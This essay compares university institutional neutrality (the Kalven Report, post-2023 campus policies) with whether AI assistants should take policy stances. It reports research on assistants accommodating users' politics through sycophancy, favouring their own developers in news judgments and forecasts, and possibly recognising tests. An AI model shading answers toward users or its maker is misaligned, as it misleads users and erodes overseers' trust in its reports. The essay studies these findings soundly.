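# Institutional neutrality and whether AI assistants should take positions on public policy

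## The question, and what it means for an assistant to take a stance

Institutional neutrality is the principle that an institution takes no official position on political and social questions and leaves its members to take their own. Universities have argued over it since the 1960s, usually with reference to the Kalven Report, a 1967 statement by a faculty committee at the University of Chicago. People are now having the same argument about AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which answer political questions for hundreds of millions of people. An assistant constantly gets political questions in private conversations and has to give some reply to each, whereas a university can stay silent on politics for years and makes its statements in public.

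Suppose a user asks an assistant whether the government should raise the minimum wage. The assistant lists the usual considerations. The user replies that they already know those and asks what the assistant itself thinks.

Whether to raise the minimum wage is a contested policy question, meaning a question about what government should do on which informed people disagree, at least partly because their values differ. Some of the disagreement is over empirical claims, which evidence could in principle confirm or refute, such as how many jobs a given rise would eliminate and how much of the added wage cost employers would pass on in prices. The rest is over value claims, which concern what matters or what ought to be done, and which evidence alone cannot settle. Two people can agree that a rise would lift the pay of ten million workers and put 300,000 out of work, yet disagree about whether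 to go ahead because one of them minds the lost jobs more. An assistant that estimates job losses has made an empirical claim. If it then concludes that the wage should rise, it has added a value claim, and readers can easily miss the shift.

People do not contest every value claim. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) treated abortion and Catalan independence as contested, but set firm target answers for climate change, where the evidence is strong, and for Nazism, where moral agreement is strong. Hardly anyone wants an assistant to be neutral about Nazism. It is harder to decide whether an assistant should be neutral on issues like the minimum wage.

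### The possible replies

The bluntest option is refusal, where the assistant declines to engage with the question. In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), Adam Johnson, a West Virginia voter, reminded ChatGPT that it had once responded to political questions with "I can't help you with that." In September 2026 the chatbot still would not tell him how to vote, but it offered to compare the candidates against criteria he chose and to reason through his priorities with him. This is reticence, which means explaining an issue and the views on it without giving one's own.

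A balanced answer gives each main side's case and endorses none. On the minimum wage, it may read almost exactly like a reticent answer, except that the reticent assistant tells the user it is holding back. Researchers do not always separate these replies from refusals. Timoneda counts an answer that discusses the topic without taking a position as a refusal, so a model with a high refusal rate in that study may still have given informative answers.

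A stance is a position on a contested policy question that the assistant presents as its own. Middle positions count, so on the minimum wage, "a modest rise, phased in slowly" is as much a stance as "double it" or "abolish it". The assistant may give a stance on request, as the user in the example wants, and that user at least knows an opinion is coming. It may also volunteer one, for instance by adding a recommendation to an answer about the history of the minimum wage.

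The last kind of reply, accommodation, shifts an answer towards what the assistant takes to be the user's politics. Johnson told NPR that ChatGPT is "just kind of a people pleaser". Accommodation is harder to spot than the other kinds of reply because it can take the form of any of them. For example, a restaurant owner who has mentioned her payroll gets three paragraphs on job losses, and a union organiser gets three on pay. Either answer might pass for a fair summary, and neither user sees the other's.

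Real cases do not always fit one category. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on a self-described liberal Democrat who was torn over the mayoral race and asked Claude for strategic voting options to help stop the Republican, Spencer Pratt. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman. The user supplied the goal, and which vote best served it is largely an empirical question, although the advice would look like an endorsement to someone who saw nothing else. An assistant could handle the minimum wage the same way, by explaining what follows if the user cares most about the number of people in work. In both cases the assistant takes the user's values as given and adds none of its own. This approach can easily become accommodation, because an assistant that guesses the user's values will produce much the same text as one that relies on values the user has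 stated.

### Where the behaviour comes from

Timoneda describes the stages of development that produce an assistant's answer on the minimum wage, which no one writes directly. Developers first train a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in very large collections of text. The resulting model has absorbed every side of the minimum-wage debate, but it is not yet an assistant. It may well follow "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?" Developers then train it on prompts paired with good responses, and a few thousand such pairs are enough to teach it to answer questions.

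The next stage matters most for politics. The model writes between four and nine answers to a prompt, and human raters rank them from best to worst. Developers use the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers as the raters would, then adjust the assistant so that its answers score highly. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, this took 33,000 prompts. If a rater has to rank a refusal, an even-handed survey and a firm "yes, raise it", the assistant learns to give the kind of answer the rater puts first. Raters also tend to prefer answers that agree with the person asking. Models learn this as a general habit, which researchers call sycophancy, and it is a large part of why accommodation happens without anyone planning it.

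Developers give written guidance on this, which OpenAI publishes as the Model Spec and Anthropic calls a constitution. But raters apply the rules together with their own judgment, and developers now also use AI models as raters, which adds at least one more step between the written text and the assistant's behaviour.

A company adds more layers when it turns the model into a product. A system prompt, a block of standing instructions that comes before the user's first message, may specify how the model should handle politics. A classifier may block some requests before they reach the model, and a filter may change an answer on its way out. Outsiders see only the end result. Timoneda cites a finding by Urman and Makhortykh that Google's consumer chatbot refused 90 percent of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19 percent in English. A filter or something in training could produce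 that gap, and we can't tell which from the percentages alone.

These layers also mean that one model can behave differently in different places. Most audits of political bias use the API, an interface that lets programmers send questions to a model from their own code. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from a group at Princeton, points out that voters mostly use the consumer app, which adds the company's instructions, tools for finding information, and a memory built from the user's earlier conversations. Even with memory switched off, the model often receives the user's full name, rough location and usage data. So a finding about an assistant's default, meaning what it does when neither the user nor the business deploying it has asked for anything different, may depend on whether the researchers tested the app or the API.

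### Having a lean and expressing one

An assistant's answer can have a slant, meaning that its content, emphasis or wording favours one side, even if it doesn't state a position. The Princeton group's audit shows how much slant and stance can differ. In the last days before the 2026 US midterms, 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races put the same political questions to their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges from different companies, which weren't told which answers had drawn on memory, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side).

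The judges found an outright recommendation in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. But counting stances misses a shift in the answers when memory was on, which moved them towards the participant's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. This shift is small, roughly a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale, and the Algorithms+Elections Project presents the analysis as preliminary. Individual answers moved much more. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off, and one rated −3 that recommended the Democratic candidate with memory on.

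It is also unclear that a model has one political lean to express, since the lean researchers measure depends a good deal on how they ask. Timoneda reviews an earlier audit that placed 25 of 26 models in the left-libertarian quadrant of the Political Compass, a popular questionnaire. In another audit he reviews, most models came out left of centre on questionnaires but answered 48 questions from real Swiss referendums much as a moderate voter would.

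A rule against taking stances limits what an assistant presents as its own view, but it doesn't remove any bias that training introduced into its choice of facts and emphasis. The rule may even make that bias harder to notice, because an explicit policy recommendation puts readers on guard more than a one-sided survey of the evidence does.

### Whose stance it would be

"Let models hold stances" sounds like a single proposal, but it could mean at least three quite different things.

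Taking a stance could mean that the developer decides where it stands on an issue such as the minimum wage and trains the assistant to express that position, much as a newspaper has an editorial line. The public may well interpret the assistant's answers this way whatever the company intends. Timoneda notes that a direct answer on a subject like abortion can be quoted as the company's position. Unlike a newspaper, the company can change its line between releases without telling anyone.

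Taking a stance could instead mean that the developer stops holding the model back and lets it state whatever position training produced. This is presumably what most people mean by the model's own view. But the developer chose the data, the raters and the rules, and *LLM Civic Discourse*, an undated primer on how language models handle politics, says the results are "not accidental". The supposed view is also unstable. According to Timoneda, earlier GPT models gave significantly different answers on abortion when asked in Polish or Swedish, so it is hard to say which answer was the model's own.

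The stance could also belong to the business that deploys the model. A restaurant trade association might build a chatbot on a licensed model and instruct it to argue against a higher minimum wage, while a union builds one on the same model to argue for it. If both organizations make clear that the chatbot is theirs, this looks like ordinary advocacy. Someone could think a developer abuses its power by pushing its own wage policy through a general-purpose assistant, yet see nothing wrong with the union's chatbot, so anyone arguing for or against "models with stances" has to specify whose stance they mean.

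### How many people ask

*Americans and AI 2026*, a February Pew survey of 5,119 adults (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that 49 percent of American adults use chatbots, with 44 percent using ChatGPT and 24 percent Gemini. Only 13 percent got news from a chatbot, but 60 percent read the AI summaries at the top of search results, so many people who never open a chatbot still get AI-written answers.

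Estimates of how many people use AI for election information vary widely. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reported from a Pew survey that 8 percent of adults were doing so in mid-October. Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project compares that with a figure of 40 percent from the National Conference on Citizenship (NCoC) and the Carter Center, and attributes the difference to how the question is asked. This is plausible, because Pew's number covers only people who were using chatbots at that moment for information about one particular election. The Project describes both figures as the share who "have used AI for election-related information", which is a much broader category.

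Other polls show that wording and thresholds alone can produce a gap this large. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 56 percent of adults said they never use chatbots to learn about politics, so up to 44 percent do at least occasionally. Semafor's *Americans aren’t using AI for news, poll finds* (2026) reported Gallup figures in which 7 percent rely on AI a great deal or a fair amount for news and 57 percent never use it for that. The remaining third or so must use it a little, and a pollster who counts them will report a much larger share of users than one who doesn't. A Change Research survey in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* found a share between these extremes, with 15 percent of voters planning to seek political information from chatbots.

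Fewer people still ask for anything like a stance. Among Pew's 8 percent, 76 percent wanted candidates' positions on issues and 40 percent wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a report on the local news site FingerLakes1.com. That 40 percent is roughly 3 percent of all adults, or several million people. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes an analysis of actual chatbot conversations by the political scientist Jonathan Nagler, in which 5 to 18 percent of queries were political and users asked for facts far more often than for judgments. So a user who presses an assistant for its view on the minimum wage is unusual, and slant in factual answers reaches many more people than stated stances do.

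### The four arguments

Defenders of neutrality at universities have relied mainly on four arguments:

- An official position overrides the members who disagree with it, in an institution that exists partly to protect their disagreement.
- A university has no expertise, as an institution, on most political questions, and no expertise settles the value claims in them.
- An institution that takes sides loses legitimacy, either because people on the other side stop trusting it or because it never had the right to that kind of influence.
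- Official positions have a chilling effect, in which people say less than they are entitled to because they fear a cost.

Each of these arguments mixes empirical claims with value claims. Surveys and experiments can show whether people trust an institution less after it endorses a candidate, or go quiet after it issues a statement, but they can't show whether a company is entitled to steer voters who trust it completely. The arguments also assume a particular kind of speaker. A university has professors and students who can publicly disagree with it under their own names. But an assistant's users mostly talk to it alone, so anyone who applies the argument about dissent to assistants has to explain who the dissenters are.

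## The 1967 Kalven Report and the protection of dissent

The argument about dissent got its best-known form at the University of Chicago during the Vietnam War. In May 1966 the university's president, George Beadle, agreed to supply the class ranks of consenting students to the Selective Service, the agency that ran the draft. According to the student newspaper, the Chicago Maroon, more than 400 students staged a sit-in at the administration building. In another protest, 200 students demanded that the university stop doing business with Continental Illinois National Bank, which had investments in apartheid South Africa. Early in 1967 Beadle asked a committee of professors, chaired by the law professor Harry Kalven, to set out the university's role in political and social action.

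Both protests concerned what the university did with its records and its money, not what it had said. The committee's answer covered both statements and conduct. *Kalven For Corporations* (Casey and Ginsburg, 2024) traces its central idea to 1899, when donors were complaining about progressive economists on the Chicago faculty. Senior academics declared that the university, as an institution, took no side on any public question. If it had no official view on economics, donors had less reason to hold it responsible for a professor's views.

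### The argument and its exceptions

The reasoning in the Kalven Committee's *Report on the University’s Role in Political and Social Action* (1967) comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. The university's mission is to discover, improve and spread knowledge. Its inquiry extends to all of society's values, so a good university will upset people.
2. Individual professors and students do the dissenting and criticising. The university gives these critics a home and backs them, but "is not itself the critic."
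3. The university can't adopt a collective position without overriding the members who disagree, which amounts to "censuring any minority".
4. There is therefore a "heavy presumption" against the university acting collectively or expressing opinions on the political and social issues of the day.

The premise about minorities contains two claims. The first is that an official position misrepresents the people who reject it, because the university issues it in the name of a community they belong to. This follows from what membership means, so no survey could refute it. The second is that dissenters will say less once the university has taken a side, a prediction about behaviour that may be false. The Yale law professor Robert Post argues in *The Kalven Report, Institutional Neutrality, and Academic Freedom* (2023) that some official positions plainly infringe academic freedom while others seem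 to have no effect on it.

The committee allowed two exceptions. Under one of them, the university must act as an institution to oppose threats from society to its mission and its freedom of inquiry. Chicago's leaders criticised President Trump's immigration restrictions in 2017 because they judged that the restrictions directly affected whether students and faculty could return to campus.

The other exception covers things a university can only do as an institution, such as owning property, accepting money and awarding honours. If one of these clashes badly enough with "paramount social values", the university should carefully assess the consequences. The Kalven Committee didn't specify what should follow, and its members disagreed. Gilbert White thought the university might sometimes withhold its business on ethical grounds. The economist George Stigler wrote in a separate comment that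 the university should behave honourably as an employer and property owner but never use those roles to promote moral or political values.

### What carries over to an AI developer

Casey and Ginsburg's paper is about whether business corporations should adopt a similar rule. They find the argument from dissent weaker for corporations, since a mining company, for example, can do its job without much internal debate about abortion. They defend corporate silence mainly on other grounds. On some issues, every firm is making the same statement, so making it does the firm no harm but also gives the public no information. On others, any statement will infuriate somebody the firm depends on. Disney alienated its employees by staying silent on Florida's Parental Rights in Education Act, known as the "Don't Say Gay" law, and then alienated the governor by openly opposing it.

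Firms might all be better off keeping quiet, but a firm that does so alone attracts attention. In 2021 the New York Times ran an article about chief executives who hadn't signed an advertisement on voting rights. Casey and Ginsburg propose that a company announce in advance that it won't comment on political matters that don't directly affect its ability to operate, so that it can point to the policy when the next controversy arrives.

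An AI company could follow this advice for the same reasons. But the advice protects managers, and it gives users no grounds for complaint if a company decides that a stance is worth the anger it causes. We have to go back to the committee's premises to find a reason that outsiders could hold a developer to.

The claim about mission partly holds. Casey and Ginsburg make an exception for journalism, and perhaps for-profit research, where the business depends on free inquiry. An assistant that people use to find things out is closer to a newspaper than to a mine. But the company behind it is less like a university, which the Kalven committee said is not a lobby. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its model to behave, lists a greater impact on "policy issues and industry norms" among the benefits of commercial success.

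The Kalven Report's claim about individual critics applies much less well to AI assistants. When a university stays out of the minimum-wage debate, its economists still publish conflicting views under their own names. An assistant has no faculty, so if ChatGPT declines to give a view, nobody else in the product offers one. The conversation has one fewer opinion, and the user is the only independent critic in it.

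Employees come closest to the overridden minority that concerned the committee. An engineer who opposes a higher minimum wage may resent helping to build an assistant that recommends one, and may keep quiet about it at work. But companies don't generally promise their engineers academic freedom, and few people would mistake an assistant's answer for the collective opinion of the staff. The engineer's discomfort is a weak reason to limit which questions the assistant will answer for hundreds of millions of other people.

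An AI assistant's users are customers, and nobody issues its opinions in their name, so a stance they reject doesn't misrepresent them, and it doesn't obviously frighten them either. *Institutional Neutrality and the Kalven Report*, a guide from the free-speech group FIRE (the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression), explains that an official position on a campus can silence students who fear a disciplinary complaint or their peers' contempt, and lecturers without tenure who fear for their contracts. Paul Horwitz, reviewing recent work on the subject for the legal site Jotwell in 2024, thought untenured professors had more to fear from their own department's statements than from a distant administrator's.

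These fears all depend on someone having power over the dissenter. A user who tells a chatbot that it is wrong about wages risks very little and can close the window. This would change if a school used the same assistant to mark essays, or an employer used it to screen applicants, because people who knew its political positions would then have a reason to hide their own.

Some people think the Kalven committee protected the wrong thing, even for universities. *Academic Freedom, Chicago Style* (2009), a post on the legal blog Dorf on Law, ranks the freedom to contradict an official position above having no official position. An AI assistant can meet that standard fairly easily, since it can state a view and then write the best case against it when the user asks.

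### One voice in many conversations

The wider public has a better claim than either employees or users. Someone who has never used a chatbot still lives among people who have, and may care whether those people all heard the same opinion. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues generally that a few dominant commercial platforms can restrict the development of diverse viewpoints. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, add that biases vary among people but not among copies of a model.

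This is the strongest replacement for the argument about dissent, but it depends on several empirical claims. A few assistants must answer a large share of people's political questions and give nearly everyone the same view or the same reasons. Their answers must change what users think or say, and those changes must together narrow public debate. The argument also needs a value claim, either that a narrower debate is bad even when opinion narrows towards something sensible, or that no company should have the power to narrow it.

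The evidence that models give similar answers is strong. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) put the questions from 195 New York Times debates, each of which several invited writers had answered, to models from five developers. Of the human essays' main arguments, 65.3 percent did not substantially overlap with another in the same debate, compared with 3.4 percent of the models'. On whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models concluded that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop pursuing total sterility. Only two of the nine human writers argued that, and one of the others wrote about religious purification rituals. The gap probably exaggerates the difference between models and ordinary people, since editors who invite several writers to a debate presumably want them to disagree.

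The models' shared answer on cleanliness was moderate. On questions with two clear sides, they took a strong position in 63.4 percent of essays, compared with 76.1 percent for the humans. So a rule against taking stances wouldn't prevent this kind of sameness. Millions of balanced answers on the minimum wage could also narrow the debate if they all listed the same four considerations and left out a fifth. The findings support variety more than reticence, but variety is hard to get. When Kim and colleagues told the models to make their essays as different as possible, a typical model still produced only about half of the distinct human arguments.

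There is less evidence that this sameness reaches public debate. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) analyses a mathematical model in which an AI system alters the opinions people express to each other, and the direction of its bias affects where the group's opinion settles. The model doesn't establish whether this is happening in practice. *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026) reanalyses six million comments to check its author's earlier finding that language models narrowed conservative speech more than progressive speech. The earlier measure depended on the length of the comments. With a measure that didn't, the narrowing disappeared, and any convergence between the two camps had ended before ChatGPT was released. The data came from only two forums, and the author acknowledges that the analysis could have missed a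 smaller effect. Still, there is little basis for saying that assistants have already narrowed political debate.

### The developer's own interests

Kalven's exception allows a university to speak up when its own mission is under threat, although one would expect the case for restraint to be strongest where the speaker has something to gain. Casey and Ginsburg extend the exception to companies. They would expect a maker of electric cars to speak out on national energy policy, and they include lobbying over a firm's own regulation in the exception. By that reasoning, a developer could keep its assistant out of arguments about abortion and the minimum wage but let it campaign on AI liability or the electricity supply for data centres.

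AI developers have a large financial stake in these questions. According to the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), developers including OpenAI and Anthropic, together with individuals such as Sam Altman and Marc Andreessen, gave over $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups ahead of the 2026 midterms. When a company testifies to a legislature, it does so under its own name, so listeners can take its interests into account. But someone who asks an assistant for advice on whether AI needs stricter rules may not consider that the assistant comes from an interested party.

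Finke and Casper tested whether models respond more favourably to bad news about the companies that made them. They gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 prompts, and had other models score how favourable the answers were. They then estimated how much better each company came out when its own models discussed it, after allowing for some models being more favourable in general and some stories being worse. On a scale from 0 (impartial) to 1 (as partial to the maker as possible), xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. If the models were impartial, results like these would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 tries. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no such effect.

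One prompt gave a DeepSeek model an article about OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek had improperly harvested its data, and asked whether this was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more. The model answered no and added, "Regulation should follow evidence, not competitive panic." Finke and Casper picked this answer because it was unusually favourable, so it isn't typical. For all four companies whose models showed a measurable bias, the newest model tested was the least partial. This may reflect progress, or newer models may be better at recognising a test.

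An assistant's forecasts can also favour its developer. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts in which a user asked how likely the AI bubble was to pop and mentioned a possible investment. Claude models gave a lower probability when the investment was in Anthropic than when it was in OpenAI. GPT models showed no bias towards their maker, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. Because forecasts are empirical claims, an assistant forbidden by its developer to take any stance on AI regulation might still give users slanted estimates of what regulation would cost.

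Finke and Casper suggest training models to disclose the conflict of interest. That would help, but in the test by Betley and colleagues, Claude often mentioned the conflict and rarely disclosed that its number was biased. A user could also consult a competitor's assistant, though this won't help with a bias the whole industry shares. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) found that models favoured AI when advising on investments, study and careers. Changing only a job's title to an AI-related one raised the models' salary predictions by about 10 percent.

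Most of this evidence is about money and reputation, and a direct test on actual AI bills would be useful. Even so, it is enough to justify reversing Kalven's exception when applied to assistants. A developer can defend its interests under its own name, and its assistant should be more reluctant to take positions on AI policy than on the minimum wage.

### Silence as a position

Declining to take positions on AI policy is also political. If governments are doing little about AI, an assistant that never suggests they do more may serve its maker's interests.

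Kalven's critics make the same complaint about universities. Peter Wood wrote *The Illusion of Institutional Neutrality* (2024) for the National Association of Scholars, which opposes what it sees as left-wing orthodoxy on campus and had long praised neutrality. According to Wood, the student radicals of 1967 understood at once that neutrality meant "You lose", because the university "would take a position by not taking a position." A university that hands over students' class ranks helps run the draft even if it refuses to discuss it.

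In The Harvard Crimson in 2024, the law professor Janet Halley argued that a university that invokes neutrality while also taking corporate action hides its position, and that neutrality could become "institutional deception". An AI company is open to the same charge if its assistant says it has no view on AI law while the company pays to elect candidates who do.

Defenders reply that a standing policy changes how people interpret silence. FIRE accepts that people may read a message into administrators' silence, and recommends that they cite the same policy whenever pressure arises. Casey and Ginsburg likewise hold that silence is a non-statement only if the institution is consistently silent. This is a good answer to the complaint that silence sends a signal, but it doesn't address the complaint about consequences, because the class ranks reach the draft board however people interpret the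 university's silence.

Assistants will also struggle to be consistent. The Google chatbot that Urman and Makhortykh studied refused questions about Putin far more often in Russian than in English, and a Russian speaker could reasonably have taken that as a message. An assistant can't stay silent as a university can, and even an answer without a stance may help one side. Whether or not this makes neutrality impossible, a developer can't meet its responsibility just by banning opinions.

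### A product of the 1960s

The other main criticism is that people have mistaken a response to one crisis for a permanent principle. Post points out that the report was controversial when it appeared, and that no major institution adopted it as policy until the University of North Carolina endorsed it in 2022. He calls neutrality "a counsel of prudence, not a principle of academic freedom", and argues that universities invite outside control when they speak on matters beyond teaching and research. AI companies have the same reason to be careful, even though they have no faculty to protect.

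Wood, writing from a different political position, also thinks the doctrine has served whoever needed it. In 1915 the founders of the American Association of University Professors wanted to stop business-minded trustees from overruling professors, whereas in 1967 the Kalven Committee was shielding administrators from students and faculty. He adds that the exception for threats to a university's mission is open to abuse because a university can stretch its mission to cover almost any cause.

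Defenders can answer that the Chicago declaration of 1899 came long before Vietnam, and that a principle may apply beyond the dispute that produced it. Tom Ginsburg argues that polarisation makes neutrality more necessary now, in a chapter that Horwitz's review for Jotwell discusses alongside Post's. He compares neutrality to a constitution, which removes some questions from debate in advance so that people don't have to fight over each one.

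Post would rather ask in each case whether a statement has chilled anyone's speech. A university can do this because it can consider its statements one at a time. A developer can't review every answer its assistant gives, so it has to settle on a general rule beforehand. Ginsburg's argument for committing in advance is therefore stronger for AI than for universities.

People may stop questioning a neutrality rule. According to the Chicago Maroon, Jamie Kalven, Harry Kalven's son, argued in 2025 that the report had "hardened into institutional dogma" and worried that it would give universities an excuse not to resist the Trump administration. The Kalven Committee had tried to guard against this by inviting professors and students to raise doubts in the university's councils about whether it was playing its proper role. AI users have no comparable council where they can challenge the limits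 a developer sets in its neutrality rule.

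## University neutrality rules since 2023 and the chilling of speech

For half a century after the Kalven Report, hardly any university adopted a formal neutrality rule. *The Rising Tide of Statement Neutrality in Higher Education* (Arnold, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) lists eight universities in the United States and Canada that had one before Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, and 148 that had one by the end of 2024. University leaders had come under pressure to comment on the attack and the war in Gaza, and a neutrality rule gave them a standing reason to decline.

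Supporters and critics of these rules both worry about a chilling effect on speech. Supporters think official statements cause it, and expect people on campus to speak more freely when they don't have to contradict their own institution. Critics think the rules themselves cause it by giving administrators a new way to silence people.

### Counting the policies

Commentators often say that more than 160 American institutions have adopted neutrality rules since 2023, as Wiens (2026) does in the Brandon Sun article *Neutrality not the same as impartiality*. *The Institutional Neutrality Myth* (Soucek, 2026) attributes the number to Heterodox Academy, the pro-neutrality membership group that published the count of 148. Heterodox Academy later raised its total to 151 and then 157, so a figure above 160 is plausible by now. But the 148 included four Canadian universities and the eight older policies.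 Without those, 136 American institutions adopted a rule between the October attack and the end of 2024.

Heterodox Academy compiled its list from news reports and information from members, and it counts every campus separately. FIRE counts a university system once, which is why it had 30 when Heterodox Academy had 157, according to The College Fix's *Fewer than 1 in 10 universities have institutional neutrality policies*. The United States has more than 2,600 four-year colleges, so 160 campuses is about 6 percent of them, but the original 148 taught roughly 15 percent of all students in the two countries. In a survey by the news site Inside Higher Ed, 29 percent of college presidents said they had a neutrality policy, though some were presumably thinking of an unwritten practice.

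The British figure of 18 percent comes from *Institutional Neutrality* (2026) by Alumni For Free Speech (AFFS), which also campaigns for neutrality. AFFS searched the published policies of 175 universities and found a commitment to neutrality in 32 of them, or 18.3 percent. Times Higher Education's *Fifth of UK universities publicly embrace ‘political neutrality’* (2026) gave the number searched as 178, which barely changes the share. The true share may be higher, since AFFS concedes that outsiders can struggle to find these policies. AFFS also found seven adopters among the 24 research universities in the Russell Group, up from three in January 2024, but this growth rate is less certain because a different organisation made the earlier count and may have searched less thoroughly.

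Many of these institutions adopted neutrality through their governing boards or state law rather than their own faculty. Boards acted in about 70 percent of the adoptions that Arnold and colleagues counted, and state law accounted for 27. Alberta has now also legislated on neutrality, passing Bill 38 by 44 votes to 16 on 19 November 2026, according to *Canadian universities face US-style restrictions on political statements* (Percival, 2026). The province will set minimum requirements for neutrality policies, and the minister can review each policy and order changes.

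The Government of Alberta's *Common sense on campus* (2026) says Bill 38's neutrality rule covers an institution's official statements on issues outside its mandate and doesn't limit what staff and students can lawfully say. The minister, Myles McDougall, cited the Kalven Report in defending the bill. David Robinson, who heads Canada's association of university teachers, told Percival that similar policies elsewhere had provided a justification for cracking down on politically inconvenient speech. Bill 38 has no express financial penalty for breaking the rule. Ohio's 2025 law does, and legislators there can cut a university's funding.

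### Do official statements silence people?

Arif Ahmed, the free speech director at England's university regulator, shares FIRE's concern about academics without secure contracts. Two Duke professors campaigning for a neutrality policy told The College Fix about a milder pressure. They imagined a colleague hesitating to "go against the policy" that a university spokesman says everyone believes in.

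AFFS cites real cases, including that of Jo Phoenix, an Open University professor with gender-critical beliefs (roughly, that biological sex matters and can't be changed). In January 2024 an employment tribunal found the university liable for discrimination against her and harassment of her. It had failed to protect her partly because it was "fearful of outwardly being seen in any way to support" her. AFFS argues that a neutral university would probably have avoided this. That may be true, but the damage came from her colleagues' conduct and the university's failure to stop it. So although the case is good evidence that an institution's partiality can hurt a dissenter, it is weak evidence that a public statement alone would.

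Surveys don't show whether a university's political positions chill student speech. HEPI's *Are students still ‘woke’?* (2026), which uses polling by Savanta from November 2025, found that British students overwhelmingly feel able to express their views, although almost half think universities are becoming less tolerant of different viewpoints. In Australia, the Menzies Research Centre's *Freedom of expression at universities* (2026) used a government survey to show that at least one in five domestic undergraduates at every public university don't feel free to express their views. Neither result separates students whose university takes political positions from students whose university doesn't. In a US survey that the Martin Center (2025) cites in support of neutrality, 40 percent of students blamed other students for rising tensions over campus speech, a problem that a neutrality rule for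 administrators would do little to address.

A better study would ask the same questions on campuses before and after they adopted neutrality, and compare the change with that on campuses that adopted it later or not at all. The many adoptions in 2024 seem to offer a good opportunity, but many universities were also tightening their protest rules in the same months. If students spoke less freely afterward, it would be hard to tell which change was responsible.

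### Do neutrality rules silence people?

The evidence consists of incidents, several from 2026. On 16 April, about two hours before Euripides' *The Bacchae* opened, administrators at Cape Fear Community College in North Carolina ordered theatre students to remove protest slogans from their set. After students and staff objected, most of the slogans stayed, including "Silence = Violence", but the students had to paint over "No Kings", a slogan of protests against the Trump administration. A vice-president said that the college must keep "political neutrality in its official activities". According to WHQR's *CFCC administration orders changes to theatre students’ stage set* (2026), the college's spokesperson acknowledged that it had no written neutrality policy.

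The same month, a University of Utah student had to rewrite a flier for an Earth Day event. The original mentioned "environmental justice" and communities disproportionately affected by climate change, according to Duke Law's database of campus speech disputes. A university spokesperson told The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) that the student government, which was sponsoring the event, was "an extension of the University of Utah", so its fliers also had to be neutral. Yet the state system's *Institutional Neutrality Speech Guidance* (USHE) defines neutrality as a limit on the positions that an institution takes. *Colleges Using Institutional Neutrality to Suppress Speech* (Moody, 2026) also reports an allegation that Pensacola State College in Florida censored a student magazine with articles on the LGBTQ+ community.

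In both Utah and North Carolina, administrators treated students' speech as the institution's own. FIRE's *How schools still abuse ‘institutional neutrality’ to silence speech* describes a similar case at the University of Texas at Austin, where an official stopped the graduate student assembly from considering resolutions against a state law on diversity programmes. FIRE strongly supports neutrality, which gives its complaints about misuse some credibility.

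A harder case arose in June, when the athletic departments of two University of North Carolina campuses posted their logos with a Pride flag and administrators had the posts deleted. Diaz (2026), in *UNC schools delete Pride posts to comply with system policy*, cites a system rule against employees speaking for the university on social policies or "political controversies of the day". These were official accounts, so the university was limiting its own speech, much as the University of Chicago did that month when it declined to fly the Pride flag. No student or professor lost the right to post a Pride flag. Ekstrand (2026), in *Here’s an alternative to UNC’s charade of ‘institutional neutrality’*, objects that deleting a welcome to gay fans also takes a side. That may be right, but the objection is about what the university expressed by deleting the posts, not about whether it silenced its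 members.

An academic department's statement is less official than one from the university's own account but more official than a student's flier. An essay in The Chronicle of Higher Education argues that Kalven's committee of professors asked administrators to keep quiet for the faculty's sake, whereas Chicago's administration has since ordered departments to do so and in 2023 even banned their acknowledgments of Native land. Heterodox Academy replies that a department's statement can be worse than a president's because it affects a closer community. Horwitz's point about untenured professors supports that reply, but a rule covering departments also gives the president's office power over groups of professors. Only 29 percent of the policies that Arnold and colleagues studied explicitly covered departments and similar units.

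PEN America, a free-expression group, thinks the main danger comes from putting neutrality into law. If a law is vague and a university could lose money or face lawsuits for breaking it, administrators will forbid more than the law does. At Weber State University in Utah, officials responded to a state law on diversity programmes with a list of "prohibited" words and concepts for guest speakers. KSL's *Weber State erred in creating list of 'prohibited' words* reports that the head of the state's university system called the list "misguided" and said the law contained no such ban. By then the university had told speakers at a conference on censorship not to take sides when describing legislation, and the organisers had cancelled the event.

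In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026), a team at MIT measures how vague a university speech policy is by having people read it and judge whether it permits each of twenty examples based on real campus controversies. If readers disagree widely about what the policy permits, a nervous administrator has good reason to forbid any speech it doesn't clearly permit.

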